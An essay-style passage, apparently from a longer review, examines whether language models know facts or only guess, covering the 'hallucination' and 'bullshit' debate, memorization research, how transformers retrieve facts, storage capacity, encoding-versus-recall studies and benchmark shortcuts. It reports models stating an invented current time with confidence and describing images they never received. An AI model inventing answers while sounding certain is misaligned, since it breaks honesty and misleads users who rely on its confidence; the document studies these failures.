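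The blogger jcuenod (2025) argues that a language model has no "know" or "don't know", only numbers passing through matrices, and that its only probabilities are those of the next word, so it has no means of judging how likely its output is to be true. However, sometimes the next word is the answer. After "Einstein was born on 14", a well-trained model should give nearly all its probability to "March". After the same words about an unknown person, it can do little better than spread the probability over twelve months. The same calculation produces very different probabilities in the two cases, and they carry information about how far to trust the answer. They are still not probabilities of truth, because the model will give a popular misconception a high probability if most of the training text repeats it.

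Much also depends on how finely one describes a process. Every human utterance comes from neurons firing, so at that level of description people also produce knowledge and nonsense by one process. "Predicting the next token" may be just as coarse. The claim of a single process therefore needs a description fine enough to separate recall from invention, if there is anything to separate. (Philosophers who explain knowledge by reliability face the same choice of description.)

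### The argument from indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reach an equally sweeping conclusion in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), but they reject the word "hallucination" for any model output. They restated their case for general readers in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his eyesight, which normally connects him to the world, has failed. In their view, a chatbot has no such connection to fail.

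Hicks and his colleagues take their alternative from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth so that he can hide it. A bullshitter, such as a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which is not.

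They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and it was designed to produce text that resembles what people write. They conclude that it is indifferent to truth in both cases. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, since its designers made it seem like a speaker with beliefs, but they acknowledge that this depends on disputed views about minds.

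On this account, even a correct answer is bullshit. But Hicks and his colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. People write more truths than falsehoods, at least roughly, so a likely continuation has some tendency to be true. Their thesis is therefore compatible with a model that gets famous birthdays right 99 times in 100, and it doesn't support the claim that right answers are luck. They also advise being wary of relying on any output, but that advice needs evidence about error rates, which the thesis doesn't provide.

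The version of the argument that relies on a lack of intentions also covers too much. The speaking clock that people used to telephone for the time produced sentences and had no intentions, but it was very accurate. Hicks and his colleagues note that a rock can't care about truth either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, is built to convince and produces text that looks like assertion. But the speaking clock's sentences also look like assertions, and it is trustworthy because engineers built it to match the time. So the argument has to rest on what developers build and train language models to do.

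Training a network to predict text can favour true answers. The training penalty is far smaller for a network that has stored a frequently stated birthday than for one that spreads its probability over the year. If the people who wrote the text mostly got the date right, training pushes the network towards the right date, but it would push just as hard towards a wrong date if they had mostly got it wrong.

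DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes the indifference to post-training instead. He argues that human raters, who compare pairs of answers, tend to prefer the confident, complete answer to the hesitant one, so training rewards the impression an answer makes. For example, in October 2024 he asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It answered 3:47 p.m., and said only when challenged that it had no access to the current time.

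DeVilling also shows how this can mislead users even if the model's internal probabilities are sound. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it states all 50 without qualification, the user has no warning about the 15 errors. This is a good reason to distinguish the confidence in a model's probabilities from the confidence its sentences convey.

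He overstates the case when he writes that truth has no influence on the reward, because raters who check facts will prefer true answers. His version of the argument also depends on a training practice that developers can change. He proposes that they reward justified confidence and admitted uncertainty. If they succeeded, the answers would no longer be bullshit by his own definition, so he can't be cited for the view that everything a language model outputs must be bullshit.

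### A word that covers every output

In a 2025 reply to Hicks and his colleagues, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they would judge the output rather than the process. Jeremy Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*, a philosophy talk that builds on the reply. First, developers now tune many models for correctness, and these models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model to a human bluffer treats it too much like a person, because the bluffer could have cared about the truth and it is doubtful that a model could. Third, a useful account should count only some outputs as bullshit.

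Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and points out real flaws that the author had missed. Hicks and his colleagues have to call both outputs bullshit, so the label doesn't help anyone decide which one to use. Calling both hallucinations has the same problem. In a passage Willison quotes, Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online claims, already finds the word "nearly worthless" now that people use it for any mistake. If people used it for correct answers too, it would lose its remaining use.

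Calling everything a language model says hallucination can still serve as a warning. Someone who hears that a model "sometimes hallucinates" may assume it is reliable apart from an occasional fault and stop checking its answers. Karpathy and Scott Logic are right to challenge that assumption. But people who check answers also need to know where the errors are concentrated, and they can't learn that from a label applied to every answer.

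Wyatt's own definitions cover both the output and the process. An assertion offered as part of an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims, and a model is bullshitting if it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. These definitions give plausible verdicts in the birthday cases. A model that invents a stranger's birthday is bullshitting even on the one occasion in 365 when the date is right, while a model that rarely errs about Einstein is not bullshitting even when it makes a mistake. Wyatt concedes that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive, since a more refined account of the process might also separate the cases. His definition of bullshitting has the difficulty described above, because the verdict changes if "answering questions" counts as a single process.

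### The octopus and the limits of form

Another argument for the sweeping view is that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

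Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things A and B discuss, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, and when A describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can pass as B with a vague compliment. Then a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't work out a useful reply.

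The octopus can still send correct answers. If B often mentioned Einstein's birthday, the octopus will send the right date, and A will learn it. Bender and Koller would say that A supplied the meaning and the octopus only reproduced a form. They conclude that the octopus did not understand its answer, but not that the answer was false or lucky. *Situating Search* (2022), by Chirag Shah and Bender, comes closer to the wording argument. It says that when a model gives right answers in areas such as arithmetic, it has happened to combine the relevant strings from its training data. That claim needs evidence about how models compute.

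The bear scene combines a claim about understanding with a prediction about failure. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless continuations, but chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. A defender can answer that this didn't test a new situation, because the web contains far more about bears and sticks than the octopus ever overheard. If so, the failure depends on what the training text left out, and the lack of meaning doesn't predict it.

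Bender and Koller also limit their argument to training on form alone, and they allow that other data, such as images paired with text, might supply some meaning. Many recent models have learned from images, and developers also reward models for code that passes tests. Whether that is enough to supply meaning is open to dispute. For the question about birthdays, a defender of the wording argument would still have to show that knowing a date requires understanding in Bender and Koller's sense.

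### Guesses without shame

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agrees that "hallucination" is a bad word, but he would replace it with "guess". *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a model with a pupil taking an exam. A pupil who doesn't know a multiple-choice answer fills in C. Asked who invented the cotton gin, the same pupil could write "Thomas Edison", a fair guess for any question about an American inventor, and could even make up an essay on the subject, citing a fictitious historian. The essay has perhaps one chance in a million of being right, which is better than none, but most pupils don't write it because they would look foolish. Alexander argues that a model has no shame to stop it and that its training has always rewarded guessing.

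The comparison to a pupil guessing in an exam is a direct answer to Scott Logic's view that false output is normal for models and abnormal for people. Alexander says that a model starts out hallucinating all the time and that companies reduce the rate in post-training. A pupil who guesses at some questions knows the answers to others, so the comparison allows that a model may do both, whereas Karpathy's "100% dreaming" does not.

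Text prediction penalises a network that gives "Smith" nearly all its probability when another surname follows, so Alexander is wrong to write that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. But it doesn't reward the network for declining to answer. The exam comparison better fits post-training that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank.

### What would decide the matter

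Everyone in this dispute accepts that a language model runs the same algorithm for every token, but they disagree about what happens inside it. Scott Logic claims that true and false outputs are causally indistinguishable, and in Scientific American, Hicks and his colleagues doubt whether a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation. Both positions can be tested. Alexander takes the opposite side in Astral Codex Ten, where he writes that researchers have seen features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates.

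A suitable experiment would record a model's activations while it answers questions whose answers were common in its training data and questions whose answers were absent from it. If no method could distinguish the two kinds of question from the activations, the sweeping view would gain strong support. If some method could, researchers would still have to find out whether the difference affects the answer. They could alter the activations that mark an unfamiliar name and see whether the model switches between giving a date and declining to give one. A model might contain a clear sign that it is inventing a birthday but still output the date, in which case the sign would not help the user.

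## The case that networks store answers and retrieve them

A defender of language models can accept premise 1 of the wording argument but reject premise 2, that a network learns only regularities, on the grounds that it also memorises particular associations. "When is Einstein's birthday?" doesn't determine a date, but the network's output also depends on its weights. If training has stored an association between Einstein and 14 March in the weights, the question only has to activate it. This reply doesn't cover birthdays that the training text never gave, for which the statistical bound still holds.

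### Labels that no pattern predicts

A network that gets familiar facts right may be relying on some regularity that nobody has noticed. Researchers can exclude this by making up the facts at random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly labelled every photograph in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One cat might be labelled "lorry" and the next "frog". They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these photographs without changing the training settings.

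The networks learned the random labels of the training photographs perfectly. On new photographs they were wrong 90 per cent of the time, which is the error rate of guessing among ten categories. The labels followed no pattern, like the random strings that Morris and colleagues used, so the perfect score counts against premise 2. The error rate on new photographs is consistent with premise 3, at least for arbitrary facts.

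Networks of the same kind do well on new photographs when they are trained on the true labels. This surprised theorists, who had usually explained success on new cases by saying that the learner was too simple to memorise its training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label results rule out this explanation, because the networks can fit pure noise and still generalise well from real data. So evidence that a network memorises doesn't show that it only memorises.

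Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason for a good learner to memorise. He defines a learning algorithm as having memorised a training example's label if the trained model gives that label, but a model trained on the same data without that example probably would not. For example, suppose a person's birthday appears only once in a language model's training text, in an obituary. The model has memorised the birthday if it gives the correct date but probably would not have done so if trained without the obituary.

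Feldman's explanation starts from the fact that many collections have a "long tail", meaning a few common kinds of item and many rare ones. Suppose a set of bird photographs covers a thousand rare species, each making up one photograph in 100,000, so that together they make up 1 per cent of the set. If a learner's training data contains only one picture labelled "kiwi", it can't distinguish a labelling mistake from the sole example of a real species. A learner that doesn't fit such examples will fail on much of that 1 per cent, so the most accurate policy is to memorise them.

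*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes another proof that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising singletons, but warns that it is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical data. Birthdays also differ from birds. One labelled kiwi helps with other kiwis, whereas one person's birthday is useful only if that person comes up again. (Stored rare examples may also help with new combinations, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues.)

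### How a model retrieves a fact

A stored association is useful only if the right prompt retrieves it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happens in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights).

Like most current language models, both are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates:

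new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Attention brings in information from other tokens, in these models only from earlier ones. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next one. Applied to "Einstein was born on", the account by Geva and colleagues would run like this:

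1. In the early layers, MLPs add information associated with Einstein to the vector at the end of his name. This might include physics, Germany and his date of birth.
2. Attention passes information from "was born" to the vector at "on", the final token. That vector now carries the relation, which is the kind of fact that the sentence calls for.
3. In the upper layers, attention at "on" extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the vector at "Einstein", and the start of a date becomes the most probable next token.

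The researchers tested this account on about 1,200 sentences per model that the model already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completed with "Apple". They blocked attention from the final token to the subject's name, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. The relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the final token before the attribute ("Apple") does.

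The researchers also converted the vector at the subject's name into its 50 highest-scoring tokens to see what it contained. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The researchers counted how many of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. When they instead averaged the vectors with which the name's tokens enter the network, the share was only 4 per cent for GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent for GPT-J.

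This increase is direct evidence against premise 2. Neither the name "Beats Music" nor the rest of the sentence contains the word "Apple", so the network must have added the association from its weights. However, not everything it adds is a fact about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". A sceptic can fairly call these loose associations between words. The extraction step then has to select the right one. The study covers only cases in which it did, so it doesn't explain how a model arrives at a wrong date.

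Researchers have revised their view of where the associations are stored. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, after scrambling the input and looking for the internal vectors that would restore the original answer. Geva and colleagues put more emphasis on the early MLPs and on attention, whose own weights often link subjects to attributes. They saw extraction by attention in about 70 per cent of predictions, so even these two models sometimes produce answers another way.

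*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. The three steps are therefore best read as describing only some models. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to edit a stored fact, but it doesn't answer the objection to premise 2, because every account places the associations in the weights.

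### How much the weights can hold

A sceptic might accept that networks store some facts but doubt that they can store many. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity using biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name and randomly chose a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. It then wrote the biographies, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The largest data set covered 20 million people.

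Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and fell to 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. They stress that this is not word-for-word storage, because a model can use what it has stored to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

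The 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found measures how well a model compresses random strings, which it might do without being able to answer questions about their content. The result also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per weight. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant of the three for facts that people want to ask about.

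Take a model with 8 billion weights. At 2 bits each, it can hold 16 billion bits. Specifying one day out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so the model has room for roughly 1.9 billion birthdays. But the dates are useless without the names. To record which N names occur, out of N₀ possible ones, takes this many bits:

log₂ (N₀ choose N)

For a million people and the 160 million possible names in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, this comes to about 8.8 bits per name. If the ratio of people to possible names stays the same, a name and a birthday take about 17.3 bits together, and the model can hold a little over 900 million pairs.

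That is a best case, because real training text isn't a clean list of facts repeated 1,000 times. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful token, and presented each useful fact 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. If the same holds for the larger model, its capacity drops from 1 bit per weight to 0.05, which leaves room for about 23 million named birthdays. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

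Estimates for real-world knowledge vary much more. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that a 7-billion-weight model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This assumes their estimate, which they did not check by measurement, that about 20 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study in which Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data to store every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because they cover different facts and amounts of training, but neither gives a firm figure for what a commercial model has stored.

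Lack of space is probably not the main obstacle to storing a birthday that appears in a single obituary. Capacity fell by half when the number of presentations dropped from 1,000 to 100, and these experiments don't show what it would be after only one.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Capacity is an upper limit, so we can't use it to work out which facts a particular model has stored or can produce. A fact is encoded if tests show that the weights hold it, and recalled if the model produces it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate encoding from recall. A model may answer wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights (empty shelves) or because it fails to recall a fact it has encoded (lost keys).

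The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion, used a language model to pick facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and to write questions about them. The model's instructions were to choose facts that a reader couldn't easily guess. After filtering out ambiguous questions with the help of web search, and checking some by hand, they had 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions divide as follows:

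- Two test encoding. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and asks the model to continue. The other gives the same passage with a direct question at the end. A typical passage is about 100 words long.
- Four test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each time in wording close to Wikipedia's and in more natural wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

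Each model answered every question eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out the few that could not be graded as right or wrong, the definitions are:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions

recalled: g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions

The models had to answer the encoding questions immediately, so that they couldn't work out facts they hadn't stored. For the other questions, the researchers tested each model with and without reasoning, the text that many models write before answering. The 13 models, all from 2025, produced about 4.5 million answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample.

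| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them. Reasoning recovered 58 per cent of these failures for Gemini 3 Pro and 64 per cent for GPT-5, within the paper's range of 40 to 65 per cent for models trained to reason. In the Gemma family, a larger model encoded far more facts, but the share it encoded and couldn't recall also grew.

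Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, such as a bassist's name. Reasoning might instead make the model's guesses more varied, so that it hits the right name more often, but in the models trained to reason, the answers became more consistently correct. The model might also infer the name from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because the questions don't require several steps, and because reasoning recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that weren't encoded. They acknowledge that inference would also produce some of the difference between encoded and unencoded facts, since a model that lacks a fact may lack related facts too.

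One weakness of the encoding test is that a strong model may complete some passages by guessing from the many clues in a hundred words of Wikipedia. Running the same test on pages about events after the model's training ended would show how often it succeeds without having seen the text. The smallest Gemma model's 14.3 per cent suggests that most answers are hard to guess from the passages, but a better model would guess more of them correctly.

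The recall test counts a fact as recalled only if the model can answer in both directions. A model that always names the band's bassist but fails to name the band when given the bassist does not pass. A user who asks only in the original direction will therefore see fewer failures than the table suggests.

### Whether Wikipedia facts are rare facts

The choice of facts is a more serious limit. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could study small models as well. They describe these facts as relatively prominent and say the findings may not apply to other sources. The figure of 95 to 98 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the world's information a model has stored.

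The study compared popular and unpopular Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell from 99.5 per cent on the most-visited fifth of pages to 94.5 per cent on the least-visited fifth. Recall of the encoded facts, without reasoning, fell much further, from 84.6 to 63.3 per cent. This is good evidence that some errors about obscure subjects that people had attributed to missing information are failures of recall. But a subject whose page gets few visits may still be mentioned often in the training text, because other websites copy Wikipedia widely. The study doesn't show whether a model would store facts about someone far more obscure, such as a person whose birthday appears only in one local obituary.

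### When the prompt gets in the way

Rewording the questions made no significant difference to overall scores in any of the 104 comparisons that Calderon and colleagues ran, although scores on some facts could still have risen while others fell. Changing the text around a question can matter, however. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again after a different introduction.

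The three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, now gave wrong answers in 4 to 24 per cent of cases. The rate was highest when the new introduction contained wrong answers to other questions. But even after an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, with one worked example, the models were wrong in 4 to 12 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after this instruction it named the Arctic fox.

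The researchers then tried to correct the errors by telling the models to be factual whatever problems the text contained. This fixed between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on questions a model had previously answered correctly, but at most about 3 per cent on questions it had never got right. The difference is hard to explain if a model is guessing in both cases. It also makes a wrong answer weak evidence that the weights lack the fact, though the frequent failures are a problem for anyone who relies on a single reply.

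### Questions asked backwards

The order in which a question presents a fact can have a larger effect. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A person who learns that Bobby Paterson was the bassist of Love and Money can usually name him when asked who the band's bassist was, so the failure looks like evidence that a model stores strings of words rather than facts.

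More recent models still show a weaker form of it. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Twelve of the 13 models showed a gap. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.

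The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish Calderon and colleagues' inference that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling one of them. When "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model can use the original direction alone: it can start from the band's name, retrieve its bassist and check whether he matches the question. Reasoning might help in the same way, by letting a model write down candidate bands and test each one.

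The recall mechanism described by Geva and colleagues suggests why the direction of a question would matter. If the early layers attach information to the name of a subject, what training attached to "Love and Money" won't necessarily be available when the network processes "Bobby Paterson". Similarly, a reader can quickly find a number from a name in a printed telephone directory, but may have to read the whole book to find a name from a number. The directory still contains the information, and a failure on a reversed question doesn't prove that a network lacks it either.

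### The encyclopedia objection

A sceptic can accept that networks store and retrieve answers and still deny that they know them, because an encyclopedia also stores Einstein's birthday and we don't say that it knows the date.

Anyone who makes this objection gives up premise 2. A model that retrieves a date from its weights isn't guessing, any more than someone who reads the date in an encyclopedia is. The sceptic can no longer say that the model's right answers are luck, and has to argue instead that retrieving a right answer isn't enough to know it.

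Unlike a book, which needs a reader to find the right page, a network finds the stored answer itself. Allen-Zhu and Li add that a model can use stored facts after further training, for instance to compare two people's birthdays. Calderon and colleagues' definition of "knows" similarly requires correct answers across different wordings and in both directions.

But that definition concerns only behaviour. A simple program with a table of names and dates, and enough rules to recognise the four questions, would also satisfy it. Most people would hesitate to say that the program knows when Einstein was born, but they would readily say it of a pupil who learned the date at school and can give no reason for believing it except having read it somewhere. The sceptic has to say what the pupil has that the program lacks, and then show that a language model lacks it too.

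## How much of an answer the wording of a question gives away

Two pupils can read the same question about Einstein's birthday, but only the one who has learned the date can answer it. Premise 1 of the wording argument describes the pupil who has only the question. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, so it can quantify what that pupil is missing.

Let Q stand for the question and A for its correct answer. The uncertainty that remains once someone has read the question is:

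H(A|Q) = −Σ P(q, a) × log₂ P(a|q)

The sum runs over every pair of a question q and a possible answer a, and P(a|q) is the probability that a is correct given q. For a stranger's birthday, if all 365 days are equally likely, H(A|Q) is 8.5 bits, the information needed to specify a day. For "What is 14159 + 26535?" it is zero, because only one answer has any chance of being correct.

A network has its weights, W, as well as the question. The uncertainty that they remove is:

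I(A;W|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,W)

Weights that store Einstein's birthday remove nearly all of the 8.5 bits. For someone whom the training text never mentions, they remove none.

In this notation, premise 1 is the claim that H(A|Q) is greater than zero, which is true of arbitrary facts but not of rule-governed ones. A network's ability to answer depends instead on H(A|Q,W), which can be close to zero even when H(A|Q) is large.

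The zero for the sum needs a qualification, since an untrained network can't add. Shannon's measure leaves out the computation needed to get from a question to its answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that counts only the information a limited class of predictors can extract. It equals Shannon's measure when the predictors have no limits, but when they do, computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. On this measure the weights do contribute to answering the sum, by supplying a procedure rather than a stored answer.

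### Hints in names and formats

Most real questions give away more of the answer than the one about the stranger, and even a hint that barely reduces the uncertainty can make guesses much more accurate. Suppose that a tenth of all people called Noel were born on 25 December and the rest were spread evenly over the other 364 days. Knowing the name would lower the uncertainty about the birthday only from 8.5 bits to 8.1, but someone who always answered "25 December" would be right one time in 10 instead of one in 365. To use the hint, a network must have learned the pattern, but it doesn't need to have learned anything about the particular Noel in the question.

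The format of a question matters even more. Four answer options leave at most 2 bits of uncertainty, and a yes-or-no question leaves at most 1. People or programs also have to invent the wrong options, which may differ in style from the right ones.

### Answering with part of the question missing

Researchers can measure the hints in a question's wording by removing information a person would need to answer it and checking how well a model still does. Early tests used language inference, where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must, might or can't be true given the premise. To build the data, researchers had paid online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

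Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. On SNLI, a large data set, it chose the right label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied set, it scored between 52 and 54 per cent. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had used shortcuts. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote the false hypothesis that she is "not" taking money for them, and words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of a contradiction. Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer and to include an invented purpose. Adam Poliak and colleagues found similar cues in several other inference data sets in the same year.

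The 67 per cent translates into bits. The three labels are almost equally common, so someone who sees neither sentence is uncertain by log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Fano's inequality gives the most uncertainty that is compatible with an error rate e when there are k labels:

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(k − 1)

Here h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right. With e = 0.33 and k = 3, the limit is about 1.24 bits, so the hypothesis alone gives at least a third of a bit, about a fifth of the information a system needs.

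Gururangan and colleagues then retested three of the best systems of the time, which read both sentences. These scored 85 to 87 per cent on the whole SNLI test but only 69 to 73 per cent on the examples that the word-counting classifier had got wrong. That is still well above chance, so the cues had inflated the systems' scores but did not account for all of their success.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the options of multiple-choice questions but not the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test in which people wrote the right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones.

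To check whether the models had seen these tests in training, the researchers supplied the question but left the options blank or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. They also did worse on two of the three tests when they judged each option separately, which suggests that they had been comparing the options. Sometimes a model could reconstruct the missing question. In 43 cases from a science test, Llama 2 guessed a question that one of the options answered and then chose the correct option. In 42 per cent of those cases, its guess meant the same as the original question. These models are old, but larger ones tended to gain more from the options, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

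### The mirage study

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University applied the same idea to questions about images. In *Mirage*, they tested models that accept both pictures and text. They define a mirage as an answer that describes, with no sign of doubt, an image the model never received; unlike a hallucination, it can be correct.

They began with 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and attached no images. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5 itself, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did neither more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a nonexistent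 slide as kidney, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate. These questions have no correct answer, so this part of the study concerns invention and not hints in the wording. (The models produced fewer mirages in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that the researchers used.)

Researchers gave four models the questions from six established tests of image and video understanding, both with the images and with the wording alone. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Averaged over the tests, the models' mirage scores were 70 to 80 per cent.

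This measure overstates how much the wording gives away because it counts lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80 per cent with images would get a mirage score of 62.5 per cent by guessing at random without them. Asadi and colleagues publish counts for three of the tests, which allow a fairer comparison if we assume that random guessing scores 20 per cent on the two tests with five options and 25 per cent on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

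| Test | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share of above-chance accuracy reached without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 45% |
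| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 35% |

The models could therefore achieve between a quarter and a little over half of their above-chance accuracy from the text alone. The same counts don't support the researchers' statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

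How much a model gets out of the text also depends on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, but they didn't examine its internal workings. The result shows that researchers can underestimate the hints in a test if they ask a model to guess.

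### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of these questions and their answers, without the X-rays. On test questions held back from training, this "super-guesser" scored higher than every leading image model they compared it with, and more than 10 per cent higher than the average radiologist. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

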